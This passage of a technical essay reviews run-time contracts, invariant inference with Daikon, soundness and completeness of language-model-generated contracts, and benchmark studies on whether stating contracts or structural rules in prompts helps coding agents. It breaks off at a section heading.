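A run-time check judges only the executions that occur. If a faulty edit breaks an invariant on a fraction p of inputs, one random input misses the fault with probability 1 − p. If the inputs are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so

```
probability of at least one violation  =  1 - (1 - p)^n
```

| Fraction of inputs that break the invariant | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 3,000 inputs |
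|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 10% | 26% |

If a random input triggers a fault with probability p, it takes about 3/p inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Conversely, after 3,000 random inputs without a violation, a tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.001. In a system that handles a million transfers a day, a fault with p just under that limit would still corrupt nearly a thousand of them.

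The value of p depends on both the fault and how the inputs are chosen. In the earlier example, the agent added a flat fee of 5 but left the old precondition in place. With 500 in account A, only transfers of 496 to 500 make the balance negative. If a tester picks amounts uniformly at random from 1 to 500, p is 0.01 and 300 tests will probably expose the fault. If the tester never tries more than 100, p is 0 and no number of tests will expose it.

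Property-based testing produces such inputs automatically. QuickCheck, a Haskell library, popularised it from 2000 on, and Hypothesis is a similar tool for Python. The developer writes a property that should hold for all inputs, such as "the balances still add up to the same total", and a generator that produces random ledgers and transfers. The tool runs the code on a few hundred or a few thousand of these. When the property fails, the tool shrinks the input by trying smaller and simpler variants for as long as the failure persists. It might first find that the forgotten precondition fails for an account with 73,812 and a transfer of 73,809, then shrink this to an account with 1 and a transfer of 1, which leaves −5. A generator can also produce whole sequences of transfers, refunds and account closures, and the tool can check the invariants after every step without anyone having to work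 out the expected balances.

Contracts fit this method well because they already contain the properties. In *Contracts in Practice*, Estler, Furia and colleagues (2012) describe contracts as automatic oracles, where an oracle is whatever decides if a test passed. Their research group's tool AutoTest tests Eiffel classes with random calls and uses the contracts to judge the results. If a random call breaks the precondition of the operation under test, the tool discards the call because the fault lies with the test. If the call is valid but the operation breaks the precondition of something it calls, the tool has found a bug.

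As Estler and colleagues point out, a stronger precondition makes an operation harder to test because more of the random calls are invalid. If a generator picks the balance and the amount independently from the same range, about half its transfers exceed the balance and test nothing. The n in the formula counts only valid calls. But a stronger precondition makes callers easier to test, because their mistakes are more likely to violate it.

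### The Ariane 5 dispute

One piece of rocket software had a p of effectively 0 on the trajectories its developers had in mind, but it failed within 40 seconds on the next rocket's first flight. That rocket, Ariane 5, veered off its path and broke up on June 4, 1996. The Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its software converted a value named horizontal bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767, and on Ariane 5 the value was too large.

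The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Its engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an error of this kind and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload under 80%, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For horizontal bias, that was true only on Ariane 4. When the conversion failed, the unit shut itself down, as its specification required for any such error, and so did the backup unit, which ran the same software. The calculation that needed the value served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

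Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argued that the underlying mistake was reusing a module whose code didn't state its limits. They proposed the precondition `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`. They answered "probably yes" to whether a language with contracts would have avoided the crash, and gave three ways it could have done so. A test with checks turned on might have caught the violation. Checks left on in flight could have raised an exception, though Jézéquel and Meyer doubted the mission could have spared the computing time. Most important to them, the precondition would have been part of the documentation, and any competent test team would have verified that each call satisfied each precondition.

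Garlington disputed every step of this argument. The engineers believed that the value couldn't get too large, so they might never have written the clause. If they had, they might have got it wrong, since Jézéquel and Meyer's own version has no lower limit and so accepts negative numbers that also can't be converted. Reviewers at the company that supplied the unit couldn't have compared the limit with Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. Nobody tested the real unit in a simulated Ariane 5 flight. The Inquiry Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the failure, and it would have done so with or without a contract.

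The Board's account also suggests that the in-flight check would not have helped. The software detected the error, but its response was fatal. A failed precondition that raised an exception would have led to the same shutdown unless somebody had also written a better response.

Jézéquel replied that he and Meyer had never claimed that contracts were sufficient or necessary to save the rocket, only that engineers must check a component's specification before reusing the component. In a response that Jézéquel published on the same page, Dewar, an advocate of Ada, found the argument for Eiffel "entirely unconvincing" but accepted the accident as a good example of why interfaces should state their requirements. Ladkin (1998) classified the accident as a requirements error, because the Ariane 5 requirements omitted the limit, and considered Jézéquel and Meyer's reasoning "fundamentally mistaken".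 He still agreed with them that the language should make programmers state their assumptions about ranges explicitly.

Only the part of the original claim about documentation holds up. The Board criticised the unit's specification for not listing the restrictions imposed by its implementation, and wrote that such a list would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. It didn't ask for the list to be executable. A coding agent that calls an old function from new code can make the same mistake as the Ariane engineers, and documenting the function's limits helps only if the agent compares them with the values the new code will pass.

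### Evidence from human developers

The argument over Ariane concerns one accident, but several groups have tried to measure whether code with more assertions has fewer faults in general. Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball (2006), in *Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality*, studied two Microsoft components whose developers used assertions systematically. They compared assertion density with fault density in each file and found significantly fewer faults in files with denser assertions. Assertions had also detected a large percentage of the faults in the bug database.

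This is a correlation, and the engineers' skill likely explains part of it. According to *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths* (Chang, 2009), Microsoft's own report on the work, the team noticed that engineers who used assertions productively tended to be well trained and experienced. Such people may write fewer faults anyway. The researchers also doubted that managers could get the same result by making assertions compulsory.

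A larger study, of 69 popular C and C++ projects, found no evidence that assertions outside test code affect defects in general. Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues had first reported in *Assert Use in GitHub Projects* that functions with assertions had slightly fewer defects. They later discovered that their tool often assigned changes to the wrong function, for example by crediting the lines of a newly added function to the one above it. When they repeated the analysis with a better tool, in *Replication of Assert Use in GitHub Projects*, the relationship was tiny and in the opposite direction. In functions that few developers had worked on, assertions were associated with slightly more defects.

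Kochhar and Lo (2017), in *Revisiting assert use in GitHub projects*, studied 185 Apache Foundation Java projects and did find a small benefit. By their estimate, the first assertion in a method is associated with 3.2% fewer bugs and each further one with 1.3% fewer. However, they took method names from the change history with the same command as the original C and C++ study used, so the same misattribution may affect their numbers.

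None of these studies can separate the effect of assertions from the reasons developers add them. If people put assertions where they have just fixed a bug, or where the code is difficult, a real benefit could disappear from the statistics or even look like harm.

Experiments avoid this problem, and Casalnuovo and colleagues summarise several. In one, researchers planted faults in Java programs. Java's built-in error detection caught 11% of them, and JML assertions caught 53% of those it had missed. In another, the quality of assertions mattered more than their number for locating a fault. In a third, computer science students who worked with assertions needed less effort to extend existing code but more effort to write new code, and their programs were slightly more reliable. Extending existing code is the closest of these tasks to a coding agent's usual work, but the experiment was small.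 I put more weight on the planted-fault experiment, which shows that assertions detect errors when the faulty code runs, though not that developers who write assertions ship better software.

Contracts can also guide later changes if developers keep them up to date. Estler and colleagues studied this in 21 open-source projects, eight in Eiffel, seven in C# and six in Java, over more than 7,700 revisions. They chose only projects that use contracts, which are a small minority. Of 44 projects officially using JML, only six had enough contracts and revisions to qualify. In two thirds of the projects studied, about a third or more of the operations had a precondition or a postcondition, and this share stayed fairly stable over time.

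Estler and colleagues found that, across the projects, revisions that changed an operation's body but not its contract were more common than revisions that changed both. The difference remained significant when they excluded operations without contracts. When developers changed a precondition, they added clauses more often than they removed them, though the effect was small. Estler and colleagues argue that contracts can't drift far from the code in actively maintained projects, because developers run them during testing and a mismatch soon causes an error. Ordinary assertions may be less durable. In the C and C++ projects they studied, Casalnuovo and colleagues found that developers later deleted or modified about 65% of the assertions they had added.

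Estler and colleagues found that most contracts were simple. In the C# projects that used preconditions, 80% to 96% of the preconditions included a check that a reference isn't null (that it points to an actual object). Some Eiffel projects used `old` in up to 39% of their postconditions, but the Java projects used it in 3% at most and the C# projects practically never. Quantifiers hardly ever appeared in preconditions or postconditions, and only five projects used them in class invariants, in 1% to 10% of cases. A rule like "no balance is negative", which covers every account in the ledger, was therefore rare even among developers who wrote contracts.

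## Where the invariants come from and whether they are right

Few repositories contain invariants that a developer could give to an agent, but prose documentation is much more common. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury et al., 2023) cites a survey that found documentation in 98% of more than 20,000 GitHub repositories. Where invariants are missing, a person must write them, a tool must infer them from executions, or a language model must derive them from documentation or code.

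A person writing invariants can draw on knowledge that isn't in the repository, such as a bank's rule that a transfer may never create money. The obstacle is usually the effort. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) think companies are more likely deterred by the effort than by a lack of training. They also point out that a formal specification can simply be a Python function that returns true or false, and needn't use mathematical notation.

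Experts also leave necessary conditions out of specifications. In *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001) tried their inference tool, Daikon, on short programs from David Gries's textbook on deriving programs from specifications. One program adds up the n elements of an array. Gries's precondition requires n to be at least 0 but omits a condition that Daikon found, that n equals the array's length. Ernst and colleagues call this condition crucial to the program's correctness.

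### Inferring invariants from executions

Daikon works in five steps:

1. It adds code that records the values of variables whenever a procedure starts or returns.
2. Someone runs the program, usually on its test suite.
3. Daikon fills in a fixed list of patterns with the recorded variables. For example, a variable might be constant, stay within a range, be smaller than another variable, or be a linear function of two others. Daikon also computes extra quantities, such as the sum of an array.
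4. It compares each candidate with the recorded values and discards it at the first counterexample.
5. It removes survivors that could easily be coincidences or that follow from other survivors, and prints the rest.

By 2007 the list had 75 patterns, according to Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*. Suppose the ledger's tests make three transfers from A to B, of 100, 50 and 120. Some of the candidates would fare as follows:

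| Candidate | After three transfers | True in general? |
|---|---|---|
| A > B | Discarded at the second, when both hold 350 | No |
| A + B + Fees = 700 | Survives | Yes |
| balance(a) = old balance(a) - amount | Survives | Yes, until someone adds a fee |
| Fees = 0 | Survives | Only while nobody pays into Fees |
| amount >= 50 | Survives | No, the tests never tried less |

Daikon wouldn't print much after three transfers. It estimates the probability that each property would hold in random data, and prints only those whose probability is below a threshold the user sets. This filter removes coincidences, but it can't compensate for a gap in the tests. A thousand more transfers from A to B, all of 50 or more, would only make the last two candidates look better supported. This is why Ernst and colleagues call the output "likely" invariants.

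The same thing happened in their array example, where they ran the program on 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 elements. Daikon found the correct postcondition but also reported that the array length n is always between 7 and 13. That range disappeared when they drew the lengths from a wider distribution. A static checker can also help sort the output by identifying which properties are provable. In Ernst and colleagues' experiments with ESC/Java, a checker for Java programs, over 95% of the properties that Daikon reported were provable.

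Endres and colleagues got much worse results when they used Daikon to find bugs. They took 101 real Java bugs that either their own method or a tool named TOGA had caught. Daikon produced postconditions that distinguished the buggy version from the repaired one for three of them, and two of those postconditions fitted only the tests. One of the two required a function to return about 1.0 or about 1.5, although the repaired function can return many other positive numbers. The selection of bugs favoured the other methods. Daikon also inferred properties from runs of the buggy versions, so step 4 discarded any property that the bug violated during those runs. Daikon is better suited to protecting behaviour that already works, which is what someone wants before an agent edits the code.

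### Two ways a derived contract fails

A language model can start from documentation instead, and so doesn't need a working program. Whatever its source, a derived contract is unsound if it rejects correct behaviour and incomplete if it accepts wrong behaviour. Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, define both terms formally. Let f be the function the developer wants, and call a program p faulty if it differs from f on some valid input. In slightly simplified form:

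```
sound:     for every input x, if Pre(x) then x is valid and Post(x, f(x))
complete:  for every faulty p there is an input x
           with Pre(x) true and Post(x, p(x)) false
```

An unsound contract raises false alarms about correct code, and an incomplete one misses bugs. A postcondition that is always true is sound but catches nothing. If a precondition admits invalid inputs, the contract is unsound, because correct code may behave in any way on those inputs. If it excludes valid inputs, the contract is incomplete, because it can't catch bugs that occur only on them.

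A function `sort(s)` should return the numbers in `s` in ascending order, including repeats. For example, `sort([2, 1, 2])` should return `[1, 2, 2]`.

| Postcondition | Correct result [1, 2, 2] | A wrong result it accepts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length as s | Accepted | [2, 2, 1] | Sound, incomplete |
| Same length, never decreasing | Accepted | [1, 1, 1] | Sound, incomplete |
| Same length, never decreasing, same set of values | Accepted | [1, 1, 2] | Sound, incomplete |
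| Same length, each number larger than the one before | Rejected | [1, 2, 3] | Unsound, incomplete |
| Never decreasing, each value as often as in s | Accepted | None | Sound, complete |

The requirement that each number be larger than the one before would be sound if a precondition ruled out repeated numbers.

In real code too, a single clause can both accept wrong output and reject correct output. *Breaking the Myth* (Zhang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) describes a Java method that puts a tooltip's text into a web page and must replace special characters, so that `<` becomes `&lt;`. An earlier technique had derived the postcondition that the result contains the original text. This postcondition accepts output that still contains the dangerous characters, and it rejects the correct output for any text with a `<` in it, because the original text no longer appears there.

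### Measuring soundness and completeness

To test soundness, researchers attach the contract to a correct reference implementation and look for an input that violates it. Completeness is harder to test because nobody can try every faulty program, so a common substitute is a set of mutants, which are copies of the reference with a bug in each. For `sort`, the mutants might sort in descending order, return s unchanged, or drop repeated numbers. "Same length as s" catches only the mutant that drops numbers. "Same length, never decreasing" catches all three and gets a perfect score, but it would still accept [1, 1, 1] as the result of sorting [3, 1, 2], because none of the mutants has a bug of that kind.

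Endres and colleagues wanted mutants that resemble real mistakes, so they had GPT-3.5 solve each task 200 times and kept the distinct solutions that failed the tests. They also included bugs that they had asked the model to insert. Postconditions caught a smaller share of the natural mistakes than of the whole set, so a benchmark that relies on planted bugs probably makes contracts look stronger than they are.

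A negative test checks a contract without needing a faulty program. It uses an invalid input, or pairs an input with a wrong output, and the contract should reject it. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that removes one element from an array. Removing the 3 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5]. The wrong output [1, 2, 4] tests the clause about length, [2, 2, 4, 5] the clause about elements before the removed one, and [1, 2, 4, 4] the clause about elements after it.

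To detect a missing clause, negative tests need an input that violates only that clause. In one task from *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the tests did not detect the deletion of the precondition N > 0 because every invalid input also violated another clause.

### How often language models get it right

In an early benchmark, Endres and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model StarChat descriptions of 164 short Python functions and asked for postconditions. When they asked GPT-4 to capture a function's whole behaviour, 63% of its postconditions agreed with the reference on all tests, and these correct ones caught 85% of the mutants on average. When they asked for only one aspect of the behaviour, 77% were correct, but these caught 52% of the mutants on average.

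They then tested GPT-4 and StarChat on 525 historical bugs in large Java projects. For 64 of the bugs (12.2%), at least one generated postcondition held on the repaired code and failed on the buggy code. That was a notable result in 2023, but it took up to 40 attempts per changed method, and the researchers could check against the repaired version, which a developer wouldn't have. At best, 39% of GPT-4's first attempts compiled and held on the repaired code, so many alarms would have been false.

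Richter and Wehrheim found that false alarms often come from missing preconditions. They asked models to write full contracts for the same 164 Python functions, a task they call NL2Contract. A tool then searched for up to 60 seconds for an input on which the reference implementation violated the contract. On the first attempt, it found no such input for 81.1% of the contracts by GPT-5 Chat, 72.8% of those by GPT-4o and 66.7% of those by CodeQwen 2.5. When models were given the older request for a postcondition alone, only 11.5% to 13.4% of the results passed this check. In a typical failure, a postcondition about prime factors held for every tested number, but the tool reported a bug for n = 1, which the developer never meant to allow. Only 12.9% (CodeQwen) to 29.9% (GPT-5) of the sound contracts were also complete, meaning that they let the tool catch every mutant.

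Postconditions are harder to write for functions from real projects. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B on 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects. On the first attempt, 62.9% of Claude's sets of postconditions passed the project's tests, but only 20.7% were also complete, meaning that they caught every mutant. GPT-5 had fewer sets that passed (48.3%) but more complete ones (25.5%). When Claude was given only the code, its share of complete sets fell from 38.8% for methods under 20 lines to 7.6% for those of 40 lines or more.

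Zhang and Zhai inspected 50 mutants that correct postconditions had failed to catch. In 78% of cases, the postconditions constrained the return value too loosely, and in 16% they left part of an object's stored data unconstrained. The second kind of gap could let a transfer change an account it shouldn't touch. In a sample of 50 incorrect postconditions, 54% misused the specification language, and in Java more than half of those mistakes involved `old`. Giving Claude a short guide to the language raised the share of its postconditions that were correct to 81.4% and the share that were complete to 28.3%.

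Prasetya and colleagues tested whether models can write full pre- and postconditions, which accept every correct case and reject every wrong one. They adapted 40 tasks so that models couldn't have memorised the answers, and ran 24 models ten times on each. Seven of the models were proprietary, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the rest were open. No model solved all the tasks. The proprietary models' wrong answers often passed most of the tests, which makes them easy to accept by mistake. The handwritten tests exercised every branch of the reference code, but 9.6% of the Claude 3.7 postconditions that passed them failed automatically generated tests.

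Wang and colleagues examined contracts whose code had already passed a formal verifier. Passing shows only that the code satisfies its contract, which is easy if the contract is weak. They ran five models (DeepSeek-Chat, DeepSeek-Reasoner, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder) in four workflows on 762 small Rust tasks. Verus, a verifier for Rust, accepted 7,081 of the results they could evaluate. They then checked whether each contract was trivial, whether it classified sample inputs and outputs correctly, and whether Verus could prove that it matched a reference contract. Only 42.3% of the accepted results passed all three checks.

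That doesn't make the other 57.7% wrong. Some checks never finished, and 55% of the flagged results failed only in the comparison with the reference, where a failed proof attempt doesn't confirm a real difference. The evidence is firmer for about 24% of the accepted results, which failed on a concrete case or had a provably empty clause. One accepted contract for a function that picks a shortest list from a collection forgot to require that the result come from the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9]. (Wang and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" the other way round, so in their terms this contract is complete but unsound.)

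Their comparison also shows why the acceptance rate is a poor target. With GPT-4o, the AutoVerus workflow had 77.0% of its results accepted, compared with 73.4% for StarVerus, but 12.6% of AutoVerus's postconditions were always true, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's.

These models are older than the best ones available at the end of 2026, so the percentages are probably too low for current models. I expect incomplete contracts to remain a problem for longer than unsound ones, because a weak clause passes every test on correct code. But Wang and colleagues' comparison suggests the opposite. Verus proved that 69.4% of the accepted contracts were at least as strong as the reference (complete relative to it), but that only 55.2% were no stronger (sound relative to it). Weak references may explain part of this difference, because a contract can demand more than its reference and still be right.

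### Turning a bug into a requirement

All of these benchmarks start from a reference that the researchers assume is correct. A developer who derives invariants from an existing repository has no such assurance. Take the faulty fee edit from earlier, which forgets to credit Fees. A model that reads only this code might write:

```
balance(a) = old balance(a) - amount - fee
balance(b) = old balance(b) + amount
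Fees       = old Fees
```

All three clauses are true of the code, and a test run would confirm them. Daikon would discard "the total is 700" at the first transfer and might report that the total falls with every transfer. Repairing the bug later by crediting Fees would break the written contract, so an agent that obeys the contract has to leave the bug in place. Prasetya and colleagues warn of this problem both for specifications that a model extracts from code and for those that a tool infers from executions.

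A model that sees faulty code doesn't always copy the fault. In Endres and colleagues' Java experiment, GPT-4's postconditions caught 47 bugs when the prompt included the buggy code and 35 when it didn't. But the prompt also contained the method's documentation, and the code helped the model write postconditions that compiled. The number of bugs caught also doesn't show how many of the other postconditions would have required the buggy behavior.

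It is safer to derive the contract from one source and check it against another. In one case, the documentation of a text-formatting method gave a maximum line width. Without seeing the code, GPT-4 turned this into a clause that no line may exceed the width. The clause failed because the code sometimes produced longer lines. A contract derived from that code could easily have allowed the longer lines and passed when tested on it.

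Invariants derived from code are still useful as a record of current behaviour. `Fees = old Fees` is reasonable to check for an edit that should only make `transfer` faster, but for the fee edit it would block the intended feature. A developer who puts derived clauses into a rules file should therefore mark which ones somebody has confirmed as requirements and which ones only describe current behaviour.

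### What a reviewer can catch

A person confirms the invariants by reading the list. A reviewer who knows the ledger can quickly strike out `amount >= 50`, and can see that `Fees = 0` will stop holding when the next feature is added. Clauses can also expose a misunderstanding that prose hides. In an example from Endres and colleagues, a function that should "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could return [1, 2, 3, 4] or, as the programmer intended, [1, 3, 4]. GPT-4 produced a postcondition for each reading. The programmer can recognise the intended one, which requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input.

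Reading is much less reliable for finding missing invariants. A reviewer has to think of repeated numbers to see that "same length, never decreasing, same set of values" doesn't fully describe sorting. Details of wording are also easy to miss. In one of Prasetya and colleagues' tasks, the program looks for a run of the same letter, so "ii" counts and "11" doesn't. All 24 models failed this task. Two came close but overlooked that digits don't count, a mistake Prasetya and colleagues admit a human programmer might also make.

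Concrete wrong results help, because a reviewer needs no skill in logic to see that [1, 1, 2] is not a sorted version of [2, 1, 2]. The reviewer can ask for several outputs that the contract accepts and look for a wrong one.

Comparing contracts from different models can also reveal a possible omission. Wang and colleagues used such comparisons, together with checks for trivial clauses, to select 61 of their 762 reference contracts for review. Two judges and then an expert compared these with the code and labelled 36 as probably defective, 20 of them because a guarantee was missing. The 61 were the most suspicious references, so this rate doesn't apply to the rest. One reference, for a function that finds the smallest number in an array, didn't require the result to be in the array. All 11 accepted contracts for that task, from five models, did. After the researchers added the clause, Verus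 proved 10 of the 11 equivalent to the corrected reference. Agreement among models is only a reason to check a reference, because their contracts can all include a requirement that the developer deliberately left unspecified.

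## Whether stating invariants in the prompt improves the code

Stating an invariant in the prompt narrows the set of acceptable programs, but it may not make a model more likely to write one. Researchers test this by keeping the task fixed, changing only the specification and running the same tests on the results. They have mostly used new programs, which have no earlier behaviour to preserve. Describing the wanted behaviour more exactly has usually changed the success rate by a few percentage points, sometimes lowering it. In one large experiment, rules about how to build the program lowered the success rate much more.

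### A contract written before the code

Gidey, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Specifications, Better Code*, had language models write a contract for a programming puzzle before writing any code, a method they call CG². The contract lists the interface, preconditions, postconditions and invariants. Each clause consists of a formal expression and an English sentence with the same meaning. They tested five open models on 1,007 competitive-programming tasks held out from training, under four conditions:

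1. The model writes code from the task description alone.
2. The model first writes a contract, then writes code from the description and the contract.
3. A copy of the model, fine-tuned on 2,056 reviewed pairs of tasks and contracts, writes the contract.
4. The fine-tuned copy also checks its contract against the description and makes up to five attempts to repair any defects it finds.

The original model, without the fine-tuning, writes the code in every condition. It gets one attempt per task, which counts only if the program passes all the tests. The models solved these numbers of tasks:

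| Model | No contract | Own contract | Fine-tuned | Validated | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 147 | 157 | 168 | 180 | 3.27 points |
| Ministral 3 14B | 181 | 188 | 206 | 212 | 3.08 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 157 | 160 | 167 | 178 | 2.09 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 159 | 163 | 171 | 175 | 1.59 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 198 | 199 | 207 | 213 | 1.49 points |

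The number rises at every step for every model, which would be unlikely if contracts had no effect. But the second condition is the only one a developer can reproduce by changing just the prompt, and it added between one and ten tasks. About four fifths of the total gain came from fine-tuning and validation.

Gidey and colleagues also report the total gains as relative improvements of 7.58% to 22.45%. These percentages are larger because they are relative to the few tasks the model solved before, not to all 1,007. DeepSeek solved 33 more tasks, which is 3.27% of the total but 22.45% of the 147 it originally solved. Even with the full method, it failed 827 tasks.

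The models also stopped solving some tasks, which the totals don't show. In the fourth condition, DeepSeek solved 32 tasks that it had failed in the third and failed 20 that it had solved. If validation had no effect and each of those 52 changes was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight. Across the five models, 112 tasks were gained with validation and 73 were lost. Qwen3.5 solved only one more task when it wrote its own contract, which is no evidence of an improvement.

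There was also no condition in which the model wrote an informal plan of similar length. A contract derived from the task description adds no new information, so part of the benefit may come from thinking about the task before coding, whatever the format.

Gidey and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5 separate parts of its validated contracts. It solved 211 tasks with only the postconditions, 208 with only the preconditions and 204 with only the invariants, compared with 198 without a contract and 213 with a complete one. The differences between the parts are too small to rank them. These invariants also differ in role from the ledger's. They describe what should stay true while a new program calculates its answer. A typical puzzle program reads its input, prints an answer and ends, so it has no balances that a later edit could corrupt.

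### When the contract is wrong

One task required adding up a quantity over every contiguous stretch of a sequence. In DeepSeek's own contract, the English sentence described this correctly, but the formal expression calculated the quantity only once. The code had the same mistake and failed. The fine-tuned copy wrote a contract in which both the sentence and the expression were correct, and the unchanged model then wrote a program that passed.

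DeepSeek had also failed this task without a contract, so the faulty contract didn't spoil a program that would otherwise have worked. The 73 tasks lost during validation are better evidence of harm. When Gidey and colleagues inspected lost tasks, they found repairs that had introduced inaccurate constraints or removed useful information. For Qwen3.5, the validator flagged 211 contracts that needed no repair and accepted 185 that needed it.

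Even after validation, human reviewers judged only 17% to 43% of contracts correct, depending on the model. Models solved 25% to 36% of the tasks for which they had a correct contract, but 9% to 17% of the tasks where the contract's main defect was an incorrect clause. This comparison exaggerates the effect of contract quality, because a task that is easy to specify is probably also easy to program.

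A correct contract can also do harm if the model hasn't been trained on its format. Guo and Huang (2026), in *Construction Contracts for Generated Embedded Domain-Specific Language Programs*, tested a "card" that lists structural decisions about a quantum circuit, such as which terms it covers and in what order. They measured how often a small model's circuit matched the reference construction. On 100 circuits of one type, adding a predicted card raised the match rate by 32 percentage points if they had trained the model to read cards, and lowered it by 13 points if they hadn't. On a second type of circuit, even the trained model matched the reference only 2% to 4% of the time. The 32-point gain is also uncertain for unfamiliar circuits, since 80 of the 100 had a counterpart in the training data and the other 20 were too few to confirm an effect.

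These cards don't describe behaviour, and a model with 3 billion parameters is a poor guide to how a current coding agent would perform. Still, the result is a reason to try a new specification format on a few tasks before putting it in every prompt.

### Contracts that a person supplies

A developer's contract can contain information that the task description lacks. Newcomb (2025), in *A Study of Preconditions and Postconditions as Design Constraints*, gave six models specifications for whole classes, which are harder to describe completely than single functions. Adding preconditions and postconditions made the first generated version correct more often, particularly in Python but also in Java and C++. Smaller models and those that had done worse without the conditions benefited most.

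A stronger model probably infers more of the contract by itself, so stating the contract in the prompt adds less. The CG² results fit this only partly. DeepSeek, the weakest model, gained the most and Qwen3.5, the strongest, gained the least, but Ministral, the second strongest, gained nearly as much as DeepSeek. If the pattern holds, the best agents of late 2026 would benefit little from a clause like "no balance is negative", but they could still benefit from a bank's internal rule that they cannot infer.

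Models can also leave out part of a contract stated in the prompt. *ContractEval* (Lim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 364 short Python tasks. The contracts came from *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), which added assertions such as `assert n > 0` to benchmark functions, partly to filter out invalid test inputs. Lim and colleagues instead generated invalid inputs and counted how many the models' code rejected. They used a solver to find inputs that violate chosen clauses and satisfy all the others, so that they could trace a rejection to a particular clause.

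Averaged over the five open models they tested, the results were:

| Prompt | Tasks solved on valid inputs | Invalid inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | 77.7% | 0.0% |
| Description with the contract in words | 72.2% | 30.6% |
| The same, with examples of invalid inputs | 71.3% | 50.9% |

The zero in the first row is little cause for alarm, because the original descriptions rarely asked for such checks. Lim and colleagues also kept only invalid inputs on which the reference solution runs normally without its assertions, so code without explicit checks would usually return an answer for them.

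The second row is more informative because the prompts stated the rules. Lim and colleagues single out this result, which ranged from 23% to 41% depending on the model, in the version of the study published in July 2026. One task was to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. The prompt required a non-empty string and a second string of length one. DeepSeek-R1 checked both lengths but not whether the inputs were strings. When the prompt also included the call `remove_Occ(2.0, 3.0)` as an example of an invalid input, the model added the missing type checks. The invalid examples came from the same pool as the test inputs, so the third row may overstate how well models would handle new kinds of invalid input. In a preliminary test, examples without a written contract had no effect.

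All five models' solve rates on valid inputs fell by 4 to 8 points when the prompt stated the contract. Overly strict checks could explain some of this. For example, if the contract requires whole numbers, a function might reject a balance stored as 500.0. The models did slightly better when they wrote the function first and added the checks in a second turn, solving 73.1% of tasks and rejecting 47.8% of invalid inputs.

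ContractEval tests only whether the code enforces its preconditions. A version of `transfer` that rejects every overdraft would get a perfect score even if it lost the fee on every transfer it accepted.

### Adding structural rules

Developers often also prescribe how to build a program. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the same web service from scratch under increasing numbers of structural rules. Users of the service can register, publish articles, comment and follow each other. All 80 tasks use the same formal document of about 500 lines, which specifies all 19 operations.

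Every task names one of eight web frameworks, in Python or Node.js. There are three further rules. The architecture rule requires four layers in separate folders, each depending only on the one below it. The database rule requires either SQLite or PostgreSQL. The last rule prescribes an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that translates between a program's objects and database tables.

| Level | Rules in addition to the framework | Tasks |
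|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | 8 |
| L1 | Architecture, or a database | 24 |
| L2 | A database, plus either the architecture or an ORM | 32 |
| L3 | Architecture, a database and an ORM | 16 |

The tests send 32 requests to the finished service and check 291 assertions about the responses. A run's score is the percentage of assertions that hold, or zero if a static check finds the code breaks one of the structural rules. Eight combinations of a model and an agent program scored above 50% at L0. By L3 they had lost 30 points on average. Qwen3-Coder-Next in the agent program OpenHands dropped the most, from 73.0% to 27.6%. MiniMax-M2.5 in the same program fell from 95.6% to 78.6%.

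The decline wasn't steady for every model. MiniMax did slightly better with the architecture rule than without it, in both agent programs. GPT-5.2 fell from 78.2% to 49.3% to 27.1% over the first three levels, then rose to 48.0% at the fourth. To save money, Dente and colleagues ran these two models on only four tasks per level, three times each, so a few failed runs can move a score by many points.

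### Lost function or broken rules

The scores fell by 30 points mainly because the services stopped working properly, rather than because the agents broke rules. Dente and colleagues also calculated the scores without setting rule-breaking runs to zero, and the average drop was still 28 points. The two ways of scoring never differed by more than 2.7 points for any combination at any level. When a language model sorted 194 failed runs of Qwen3-Coder-Next by cause, it attributed 71% to logic errors and 1% to a broken rule.

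This doesn't establish that the agents followed the rules well. If a service fails nearly every assertion, setting its score to zero hardly changes the average, so broken rules in such runs have little effect on the comparison. The static checks are also lenient. The ORM check looks for evidence such as an import of the library, but an agent can add the import and still write its database queries by hand. The architecture check accepts three of the four layers and reports a forbidden import only when a lower layer imports from a higher one. An agent could therefore pass the check while skipping the service layer and connecting request handlers directly to the database code, which the prompt forbids.

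### Whether the rules or the work caused the decline

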